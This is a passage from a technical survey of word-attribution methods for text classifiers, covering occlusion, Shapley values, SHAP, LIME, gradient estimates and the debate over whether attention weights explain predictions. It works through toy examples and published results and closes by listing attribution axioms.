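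Harbecke and Alt measured the correlation between the two kinds of attribution on three tasks. It averaged 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The last figure may be the lowest because deletion tends to create grammatical errors and a language model tends to repair them. The correlations show that the choice of method affects the attributions, but not which method describes the classifier better.

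Kim and colleagues argued that substitutes are better. In 500 reviews, words that annotators had marked as neutral got an average attribution of 0.053 with substitutes and 0.175 with padding tokens. The lower attribution makes the highlights more plausible, but a network may really respond to neutral words. Kim and colleagues did not test plain deletion. Pham and colleagues did, and found no evidence that substitutes were better, except in one test that favoured substitutes by design because it used BERT to replace words.

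Pham and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts the word "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. If a classifier returns 1 when the text contains "hot" and 0 otherwise, deletion gives "hot" an attribution of 1. The formula gives it only 1 − 0.9997, or 0.0003, because the substitutes are almost always "hot" itself. When they randomised the final layer of a real classifier three times, the value for "hot" stayed near zero each time. Many words are easy to guess. Across the three datasets, BERT correctly guessed the missing word 49 to 65% of the time.

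*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) defends the low values on the grounds that a word adds little information if its context already makes it predictable. This is true of the information in the text, but someone who wants to know which words the scorer uses needs the result from deletion, because the imaginary classifier uses only "hot".

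### Redundant words

Occlusion fails, whatever the replacement, when several words have the same effect and any one of them is enough. In the toy scorer min(1, *a* + *b*) with *a* = *b* = 1, removing either word reduces the sum from 2 to 1, so the score stays at 1. Both words get zero, although removing both would lower the score to 0. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where the classifier may reach the same verdict with any one of the adjectives missing. Similarly, if an essay makes its main point three times, removing any one of those sentences could leave the score unchanged.

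Leave-one-out can also assign too much credit. You et al. give the example of a function that multiplies its three inputs. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Setting any one of them to zero makes the output zero, so each input gets the full 24, and the attributions add up to 72.

Removing groups of words reveals such effects, but the number of groups grows quickly with the length of the text. A 20-word review has 190 pairs of words and more than a million possible groups. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained a second network to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted class. The second network decides whether to keep or remove each word. It earns a reward if the class changes, and a larger one if it removed fewer words. On hotel reviews, it mostly found phrases about the aspect that the scorer was rating, such as the service or the rooms.

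The search had to remove more words to change the predictions of a recurrent network than those of a network with attention, and it sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the network with attention was better. But the search is only approximate, so it may also have removed more words because it missed a smaller set that would have changed the prediction.

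### "Not good": Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Negation is a simple case in which the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose a scorer returns these scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "good" | 1 |
| "not good" | −1 |

Removing "not" from "not good" raises the score from −1 to 1, so leave-one-out gives "not" −2. Removing "good" raises the score from −1 to 0, so "good" gets −1. The two attributions add up to −3, while the whole phrase scores only 1 point less than the empty text. Leave-one-out counts the interaction between the words twice, because removing either word destroys it.

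Shapley values avoid the double counting by building the text up from nothing. If "not" comes first, it adds 0 and "good" then adds −1. If "good" comes first, it adds 1 and "not" then adds −2. Averaged over the two orders, "not" gets −1 and "good" gets 0. The attributions now add up to −1, as completeness requires. In general, the Shapley value of word *i* in a text of *n* words is

Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

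The sum covers every group *S* of the other words, including none or all of them, and |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

The zero for "good" is correct as an average, but it could easily mislead a reader, because "good" raises the score by 1 on its own and lowers it by 1 after "not". Three numbers would be more informative: 0 for "not", 1 for "good" and −2 for the combination. These also add up to −1, but a highlight with one colour per word can't show the third number. Shapley values solve the redundancy problem more convincingly. In min(1, *a* + *b*) with both words at 1, whichever word is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

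Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every possible group of words, which takes 1,048,576 runs for a 20-word review. SHAP, a framework published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, includes ways to estimate the values from a sample. One method adds the words one at a time in several random orders and averages the change in score from each word. A hundred orders of a 20-word text take about 1,900 runs. The attributions always add up to the right total, because the changes within each order do, but the individual values contain sampling error. For "not good", a single order gives "not" either 0 or −2, and the average over 100 random orders is typically about 0.1 away from the true value of −1. Another method, Kernel SHAP, scores a sample of word groups and fits a linear model to the results, weighted so that its coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

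LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, also fits a linear model. It removes random words from the text many times, scores the resulting texts, and assigns each word a number so that together the numbers best predict the scores. Texts closer to the original get more weight in the fit, and the result depends on how much more. The table shows the fit to all four versions of "not good", first with equal weights and then with weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each single word and 0.25 for the empty text.

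| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Shapley values | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| LIME, equal weights | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| LIME, more weight near the full text | −1.33 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

The LIME values approach those of leave-one-out as the weight of the empty text approaches zero. But no linear model can reproduce all four scores. With equal weights, the best fit misses each score by 0.5, and its constant term is 0.5 although the empty text scores 0. The number of samples also matters. Zaman and Belinkov used 50 per text, and Pham and colleagues used 1,000.

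SHAP and LIME both run the model on texts with many words missing, so unfamiliar input is a bigger problem for them than for leave-one-out. LIME removes half the words on average. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, this lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 16 to 26 points.

The choice of replacement therefore matters more for these methods. Hase and colleagues removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured how accurate BERT and RoBERTa, a related network, remained. Accuracy was highest when they used mask tokens or stopped the network from attending to the removed tokens, a method that also keeps the other words in their original positions. With BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Substitutes from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

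Hase and colleagues used accuracy to measure how familiar the altered texts were to the network. However, a language model that has to fill in most of a sentence may produce fluent text with the opposite sentiment, which would lower accuracy even though the text looks natural. Pham and colleagues got a more favourable result when they filled LIME's gaps with BERT's most likely words. The words that LIME then ranked highest were slightly more important in tests that removed them and retrained the classifier, although they matched the words people had highlighted slightly less well.

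### Gradients as an estimate of replacement

A gradient can estimate the effect of replacing a word without running the scorer on the altered text. Let *b* be a null embedding, such as that of the padding token, which takes the place of the word's embedding *xᵢ*. If the other words stay the same and the embedding moves by a small step *d*, the score changes by approximately the slope times the step:

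*f*(after the step) ≈ *f*(*x*) + (∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*) · *d*

Replacing the word is a step of *d* = *b* − *xᵢ*. Substituting this and subtracting the new score from the old one gives

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *b* in place of *xᵢ*) ≈ (∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*) · (*xᵢ* − *b*)

If the null embedding is all zeros, the right-hand side is gradient x input. Two papers use the formula to divide a reward among the tokens of a language model's answer. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a padding token for the null embedding, and *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses zeros.

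As with the baseline of integrated gradients, the choice of null embedding can change the sign of the result. If the padding token's embedding is (0.5, 0.5), the three tokens from the earlier gradient x input example get these estimates:

| Token | Null embedding of zeros | Padding token |
|---|---|---|
| "drags" | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| "the" | 0.14 | −0.56 |
| "plot" | 0 | −0.7 |

Wu and colleagues prefer the padding token because it is in the network's vocabulary but almost never appears inside an answer. In some of their networks, however, it also marks the end of a document, so it may not be neutral in the middle of a sentence.

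A bigger problem is that replacing a word is not a small step. In the toy scorer min(1, *a* + *b*), let *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, where *b* again stands for the second word. The sum is 2, so the score is 1 and the slope is zero. The estimate for removing the first word is 0 × (2 − 0) = 0, but the score falls from 1 to 0. Leave-one-out gets this case right because it runs the scorer on the altered input.

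For smooth scorers, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) divides the effect of occluding a word into a first-order term, which gradient x input represents, and higher-order terms for the same word, which gradient x input omits. The higher-order terms describe how the slope changes as the word's embedding moves. There are no terms for changes in other words because those words are the same in both texts, according to the proof in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020).

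Integrated gradients includes slopes from further away, but it can also disagree with occlusion on real networks. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, compared the two on networks that answered questions such as which of two films came out earlier. They replaced "earlier" with "later", which reverses the right answer. A network that answers both versions correctly must be using that word, so an attribution should give it a higher value than unimportant words in the question. Occlusion with mask tokens did so in 16% of cases for the smallest network and 67% for the largest. Integrated gradients, with mask tokens as its baseline, did so in 86% of cases for the smallest network and 34% for the largest.

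The largest network answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly, so its low figure for integrated gradients suggests that the method missed a word the network needed. The high figure for the smallest network is harder to interpret. Ray Choudhury and colleagues found that this network gave exactly the right answer to 87% of the original questions with the most common comparison words, but to only 28% of the rest. It may have depended too heavily on a few familiar words, which integrated gradients would then have highlighted correctly.

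## Attention weights and the experiments that altered them

Attention weights are the easiest attributions to obtain, because a scorer already computes them to produce a score. Software only has to read them out and colour the words. Many papers of the 2010s presented the resulting heat-maps as explanations, usually without checking whether the highlighted words had determined the output. In 2019, three studies tested this by changing the weights and observing the output. They reached different conclusions, partly because they used different criteria for what counts as an explanation.

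### How a network computes the weights

A recurrent scorer with a single attention layer first computes a hidden vector *hₜ* for each position *t* in the text. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, write the next steps as

*uₜ* = tanh(*Whₜ* + *b*)

*αₜ* = exp(*uₜ* · *c*) / Σₛ exp(*uₛ* · *c*)

Training sets the values of *W*, *b* and *c*. A position that matches the vector *c* better gets a larger weight *αₜ*. If three positions have products of 1.10, 1.10 and 1.39 with *c*, their weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The network multiplies each hidden vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to the classifier. A heat-map shows *αₜ* as the importance of word *t*.

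A transformer has many more weights. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head has its own queries and keys. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* comes from a softmax over the values

*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*

where *d* is the number of entries in a key. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A text of 128 tokens therefore produces 144 tables of 128 by 128 weights, or about 2.4 million numbers. To get one number per token, researchers often average the heads of the last layer and keep only the weights from the classification marker, the special position whose vector the classifier reads.

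### What a weight leaves out

An attention weight does not describe the vector it multiplies. In the invented example below, the scorer's output is the first entry of the weighted sum.

| Position | Weight | Vector | Weight × length of vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.3 | (4, 3) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| "drags" | 0.3 | (−3, 4) | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Full stop | 0.4 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.12 |

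The full stop has the largest weight but contributes the least, because its vector is short. "Superb" and "drags" have equal weights, although one raises the score and the other lowers it.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, correct for the length of the vectors. They write the output of a head at position *i* as

*yᵢ* = Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ* *f*(*xⱼ*)

where *f*(*xⱼ*) is the value vector of token *j* after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Their measure of how much token *j* contributes is the length of the whole term, ‖*αᵢⱼ* *f*(*xⱼ*)‖.

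Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to commas, full stops and the separator, a marker that ends each passage. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through the network and found that these tokens mostly have short vectors, so they contribute little despite their large weights. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The result supports an earlier hypothesis that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information to collect. BERT also shortens the vectors of frequent words in general, but does not give them smaller weights. A word's frequency rank, which is higher for rarer words, had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and only 0.06 with its weight.

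Lengths have no sign, however, so "superb" and "drags" both get 1.5 in the table. Long vectors can also cancel each other out in the sum.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient restores the sign:

*αᵢⱼ* × ∂*f*/∂*αᵢⱼ*

Here *f* is the score. In the example, the slope of the score with respect to each weight is the first entry of its vector, so the products are 1.2, −0.9 and 0.12. These match the contributions in the last column and add up to the score of 0.42. In a deeper network the score is not linear in the weights, so the product is only a first-order estimate. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, derive it by approximating the score around a baseline in which all weights are zero. A softmax cannot produce that baseline because its weights must add up to 1.

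Eggen and colleagues then follow an existing method that sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying, and average the products over all *L* layers and *H* heads:

*M* = (1/*LH*) Σ *A* ∘ max(0, *G*)

*A* is the table of a head's attention weights, *G* is the table of their gradients, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. This version highlights only words that support the chosen class, so "drags" would get zero. That may suit a reader who wants the reasons for a classification, but it leaves out the words that counted against it.

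### Weights on positions, not words

An attention weight applies to a position, and the vector at that position may already hold information from other words, such as a "not" several words earlier. Neither correction accounts for this mixing, which increases from layer to layer in a transformer.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens. Each layer also copies a token's old vector forward through a so-called residual connection, which rollout treats as half of the new vector. If *Wₗ* is the table of attention weights in layer *l*, averaged over the heads, and *I* is the identity matrix, then

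*Rₗ* = (0.5*Wₗ* + 0.5*I*) × *Rₗ₋₁*

starting from *R₀* = *I*. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the same calculation in terms of paths. The share that flows along one path is the product of the weights on it, and the shares of all paths between two tokens add up.

Suppose a two-layer scorer reads "not good" and takes its score from the position of "good". In the first layer, "good" gives "not" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while "not" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "good" gives "not" 0.1 and itself 0.9, so a heat-map of that layer would barely highlight "not". Including the residual connection changes the weights of "good" to 0.4 and 0.6 in the first layer and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Rollout then gives "not" 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43 and "good" 0.57.

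Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the output position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, while raw weights are not. But the computation needed for attention flow grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes about 10,000 times as much.

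They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared the results with gradients and with blank-out, a form of leave-one-out occlusion that replaces each token with an unknown-word token. They also ran a sentiment test on a small version of BERT, with gradients as the only comparison. The table gives the average rank correlations.

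| Weights used | Verb number, blank-out | Verb number, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Raw weights, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow, last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout clearly improves on the last layer's weights for verb number, but the first layer's raw weights do almost as well, since each position there still mostly represents its own word. For sentiment, which is closer to what most text scorers do, every variant has a correlation near zero.

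Rollout also assumes that every residual connection contributes exactly half of the result, and it ignores vector lengths and the feed-forward networks between attention layers. It gives the same map for every class because its formula doesn't use the model's output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises Abnar and Zuidema's evaluation for comparing their methods only with raw attention. Its method propagates relevance and gradients through the attention layers to produce a separate map for each class.

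### Other weights, same output

The dispute over attention began with recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

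For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradients and by leave-one-out. The gradient measure was in effect the absolute value of gradient × input, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. A τ of 0.4 means two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. The table shows the average τ with attention for one class in each of four datasets. The figures for the other class differ by less than 0.1.

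| Task | Gradients, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradients, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The simple network processes each word separately before the attention layer, so its positions hold no information from other words. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network's correlations were low because its positions do mix information from different words. The simple network's higher correlations support this explanation, although its high correlation with gradients is partly built in, because each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor when attention is held fixed. The correlation with leave-one-out was also higher in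 the simple network, by about 0.375 on average.

When attention agrees poorly with another method, either one may be at fault. In the toy scorer min(1, *a* + *b*) with both words at 1, gradients and leave-one-out both give each word zero, while equal attention weights would match the Shapley values. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, but pointed out that the two agreed better with each other than with attention on almost all tasks, by more than 0.2 on average. This makes random noise an unlikely explanation for attention's low agreement with them. It is weaker evidence that attention is at fault, because gradients and leave-one-out can both miss the importance of redundant words.

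In a second, more direct test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden vectors of a trained network unchanged, shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally had a very large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 in classification tasks. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no position has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

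In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was". The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat-map highlighting "waste" is misleading, because the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction. The main exception was the diabetes task, where changing the weights usually changed the prediction when the network had detected diabetes, probably because the prediction depended on a few telling words.

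Such substitutions can work when all positions would contribute similar amounts to the score. If the hidden vectors at three positions would contribute 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 with full weight, any set of attention weights gives a score between 1.9 and 2.1. The recurrent network has already spread the relevant information over all positions, so the attention layer can do little more than average nearly identical values, and the score hardly depends on the weights. Bibal and colleagues report a later study that found this pattern, with all tokens having roughly the same influence on the prediction.

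### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention identifies the important vectors among those that the attention layer receives, not whether it identifies the important words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and counted how often the predicted class changed. The networks classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

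The published discussion of tests that removed a single weight mainly covers recurrent networks that attended to sentences rather than words, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the prediction in only about 9 to 14% of texts, but the sentence may still have been important in the others. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough for the prediction, so this test has the same weakness as leave-one-out occlusion. The class can also stay the same while its probability falls.

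Serrano and Smith therefore also measured the change in all the class probabilities. The sentence with the largest weight nearly always had more effect than a randomly chosen one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. But the weights predicted the size of the effect poorly. A sentence with a weight 0.4 higher than another's often had nearly the same effect.

Their comparison of rankings is more informative because it accounts for redundancy. They removed positions in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. They compared the ranking by attention weight with a random order, with a ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and with a ranking by the product of weight and gradient.

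Removing items in order of attention often changed the prediction with fewer removals than a random order, but it usually took more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention in more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Ordering by the product of the two often took slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone. Part of the gap between attention and the gradient probably arises because attention weights have no sign. A sentence with a large weight may count against the predicted class, so that removing it strengthens the prediction, whereas the gradient ranks such a sentence last.

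The amount of mixing between words also affected these results. Recurrent networks that attended to single words often kept their prediction until most of the positions had been removed. Networks that mixed only neighbouring words changed their prediction sooner, and those with no mixing changed it sooner still. Without mixing, attention ranked the positions about as well as gradients or better. An attention heat-map is therefore more likely to be accurate in a network that processes each word separately, but few modern scorers do this.

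### Training networks with different attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their substitute weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights for each text separately. The average film review has 179 words, and the new weights had to preserve only one output, so the search had a lot of freedom and its success is hardly surprising.

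Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every position the same weight and comparing their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics. They excluded the last two tasks because altering weights that a network barely needs proves little. Jain and Wallace had also found their lowest correlations on the baseball and hockey posts.

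Next, they trained entire networks to imitate the original's predictions while using attention as different as possible. The training minimised

(difference in predictions) − *λ* × (difference in attention weights)

where a larger *λ* puts more emphasis on different attention. This is a stricter test than Jain and Wallace's, because a single set of parameters has to produce the new weights for every text.

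Training could still change the attention weights considerably with almost no loss in F1. On full film reviews, a network trained only to copy the original model's predictions ended up with attention close to the original, with a divergence of 0.043 and an F1 of 0.906. When training put more pressure on the attention to differ, the divergence rose to 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69, while F1 stayed at 0.905. However, the networks' predictions changed more for a given difference in attention than in Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that the original experiment had exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated.

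In their final test, they checked whether the learned weights contain useful information about the words themselves. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the words using weights from another source. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
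| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped most on three tasks and nearly tied for best on the fourth. The weights from the network trained to differ helped less than equal weights on both review tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the attention layer learns something meaningful about words in ordinary training, and that the alternative weights don't capture it.

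That conclusion is sound, but it is more about whether the weights are useful than whether they are faithful. A list of sentiment words from a dictionary would probably also help the simple network, but it would reveal nothing about how the recurrent network reached its prediction. The recurrent network also processes the whole text before it sets the weights. It may give more weight to positive words in reviews it already classes as positive, in which case the weights pass its prediction on to the simple network. The last row does not show unfaithful weights either. The network trained to differ made accurate predictions with its odd weights, presumably because the positions it attended to held information from other words.

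### Whether an explanation must be unique

The two papers also disagree about whether one prediction can have several valid explanations. Jain and Wallace treat different weights that produce the same output as evidence against the original explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that more than one explanation can be valid. For the film described as "great, superb and beautiful", a heat-map that highlights only "superb" would be incomplete but not false.

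This reply works for explanations meant to show sufficient evidence, but it does not defend the stronger claim that the network produced its output because it attended to "superb" rather than to something else. That claim is false for this text if the output would be the same with attention on "was", even if "superb" was sufficient evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that uniqueness is a reasonable requirement under a strict definition of transparency, and they advise against treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their search may have found additional plausible explanations.

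In 2022, Bibal and colleagues reviewed the many studies that followed and found that whether attention explains a network's output depends on the task. One study they describe argues that attention over a single text, as in sentiment classification, works like a gate that lets information through, so its weights do not explain the network's reasoning. That argument does not cover the self-attention in transformers. Other studies found attention heads in BERT and GPT-2 that consistently follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. These patterns show what a network has learned in general, but not why it gave a particular text its score.

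Bibal and colleagues also describe a cause of misplaced attention that applies to any scorer trained this way. If someone adds meaningless tokens such as A, B and C to every document, a network can learn to use one to represent positive words and another to represent negative ones. The attention layer, which has access to the document, selects the token that matches its sentiment and so passes the answer to the rest of the network. The heat-map then highlights a letter that carries no information about the text.

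### The sign test

Most of these experiments measured how important a word was but not whether it supported the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They took the word with the largest attribution in absolute value and calculated its leave-one-out value, the drop in the predicted class's probability when the word is removed. If the two numbers have opposite signs, the method has failed on that text. Raw attention weights are always positive, so they fail whenever removing the top word raises the probability. They averaged the results over three ways of removing the word (deletion, mask tokens and blocked attention) and tested nine attribution methods on nine datasets of texts and images.

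In one example, a restaurant review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the network labels it negative. Raw attention assigns both phrases positive values, as if both had supported the negative label. Weighting by vector lengths has the same problem.

They also separated two ways gradients might help. Multiplying a weight by only the sign of its gradient keeps the same word ranked highest but corrects whether that word counts as supportive. Multiplying by only the gradient's size may change which word ranks highest, but that word always counts as supportive. The table gives the share of failures on restaurant reviews and news topics.

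| Attribution | Restaurant reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Both parts helped, and together they nearly eliminated the failures. The text networks in this experiment had a single attention layer close to the output, where weight times gradient almost exactly equals a token's contribution, as in the full stop example. Nearly all methods failed more often as Liu and colleagues added layers. The failure rate of weight times gradient was up to 14 percentage points higher in transformers, which they tested on questions about images.

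The test is strict because it counts even a tiny rise in confidence as a failure, though removing a word can cause small shifts for unrelated reasons. It also treats raw attention weights as if they showed the direction of a word's effect, which a careful user would not claim. But it is lenient in checking only one word per text, so a method can pass even if it is wrong about the direction of every other word it highlights. The clearest practical lesson is that nobody should read an unsigned attention map as a list of reasons for a grade, since almost a third of the top words in the restaurant reviews lowered the probability of the predicted class.

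### Large language models

Scorers built on large language models inherit these problems and also have attention sinks, which *Surgery* (2026) describes as ubiquitous in both small and large language models. The first few tokens of a text attract a disproportionate share of the attention even when they mean nothing. An unprocessed heat-map of an essay might therefore highlight its opening words regardless of the grade. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow also favour the beginning of the text in models where each token can attend only to earlier ones, unless the weights are first adjusted for the number of tokens that each position can see.

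More recently, researchers have mostly tried to extract explanations from attention rather than debate whether attention is itself an explanation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the observation that some heads are more useful than others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest of three field goals in a football report. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all heads mixes the useful signal with the rest.

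Their method gives each head a coefficient *θ* and calculates the attribution of a passage as

Σ *θₗₕ* × (attention of head *h* in layer *l* to the passage)

To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random passages from a set of training examples and fit the formula to the resulting changes in the model's output. The fitted formula can then be applied to a new text without removing anything from it. Its attributions were about as accurate as those of methods that remove passages from every new text, and took several times less computation. They also remained accurate in cases where a simple average over heads did not. When the researchers used the attributions to delete unimportant passages from the material for a question, the models' answers improved.

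The result shows that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of removal. It doesn't validate the ordinary heat-map, because the coefficients come from removal experiments. The method also shares the weaknesses of occlusion, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained and evaluated it on texts with passages missing. For a prompted scorer that returns a rating token, the same procedure could make occlusion practical on long essays.

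Eggen and colleagues combine attention with Shapley values, replacing the model's output in the Shapley calculation with a sum of gradient-weighted attention. This avoids running the model on many partial texts, but the resulting values describe the substitute rather than the model. In the simplest of their three versions, the value of a group of tokens is the sum of the attention terms from the classification marker to each token. Because that sum contains no interactions between tokens, each token's Shapley value equals its own term, so the calculation gives the same result as multiplying attention weight by gradient.

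Gradients with respect to attention also predict the effects of altering it. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compared these gradients with direct changes to attention heads in translation models that use context to resolve ambiguous phrases. The gradients correlated with the results of the direct changes and needed over 96% less computation, which let the study cover 50 linguistic phenomena in four models. It also found signs that several heads perform the same function. Changing a single head may therefore have little effect even if its function matters, just as removing one of several redundant words may.

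*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that raw attention is not always faithful and that adding gradients improves it. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared plain gradients with two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, on 60 language model failures in tasks such as mathematics and programming. Altering the input according to the attributions from either CP-LRP or AttnLRP corrected every failure, but using those from plain gradients did not. AttnLRP was more precise than CP-LRP in this test, but CP-LRP did better in You and colleagues' comparison with leave-one-out. The better rule may therefore depend on the model and the test.

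Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, altered the attention weights directly, as experiments in 2019 had. They added a constant to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer and head of four language models. At the strongest setting, these tokens received 16 to 24% more attention at a distance of five tokens. The extra attention had no effect on predictions in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. The larger Llama model showed early signs of harm, and the effects in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out.

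The experiment has clear limits. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters, the Llama tests used only two random seeds each, and Dangal and Shakya did not check that attention had increased at the longer distances where they measured the effects. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because none of the models had been trained with the altered weights. Still, the study found that the prepositions themselves could matter. In OPT-1.3B, replacing them hurt predictions more than replacing an equal number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words contribute through the information the model stores at their positions, and that the amount of attention they receive is a poor measure of it.

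## What mathematical results establish

The experiments described so far tested particular networks on particular texts. A proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, so some researchers have tried to settle mathematically which attribution methods to trust. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, a paper from Google, gives a practical reason for doing so. When an experiment produces an odd heat-map, the fault may lie with the altered input, the model or the attribution method, and the researchers could not think of an experiment that reliably told the three apart.

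### The axioms

An axiom, in this literature, is a property that a method should have for every model and every input. The most common ones are:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the score minus the baseline's score |
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution |
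| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs |
| Symmetry | Two features with the same role and the same values get the same attribution |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that return the same output for every input get the same attributions |

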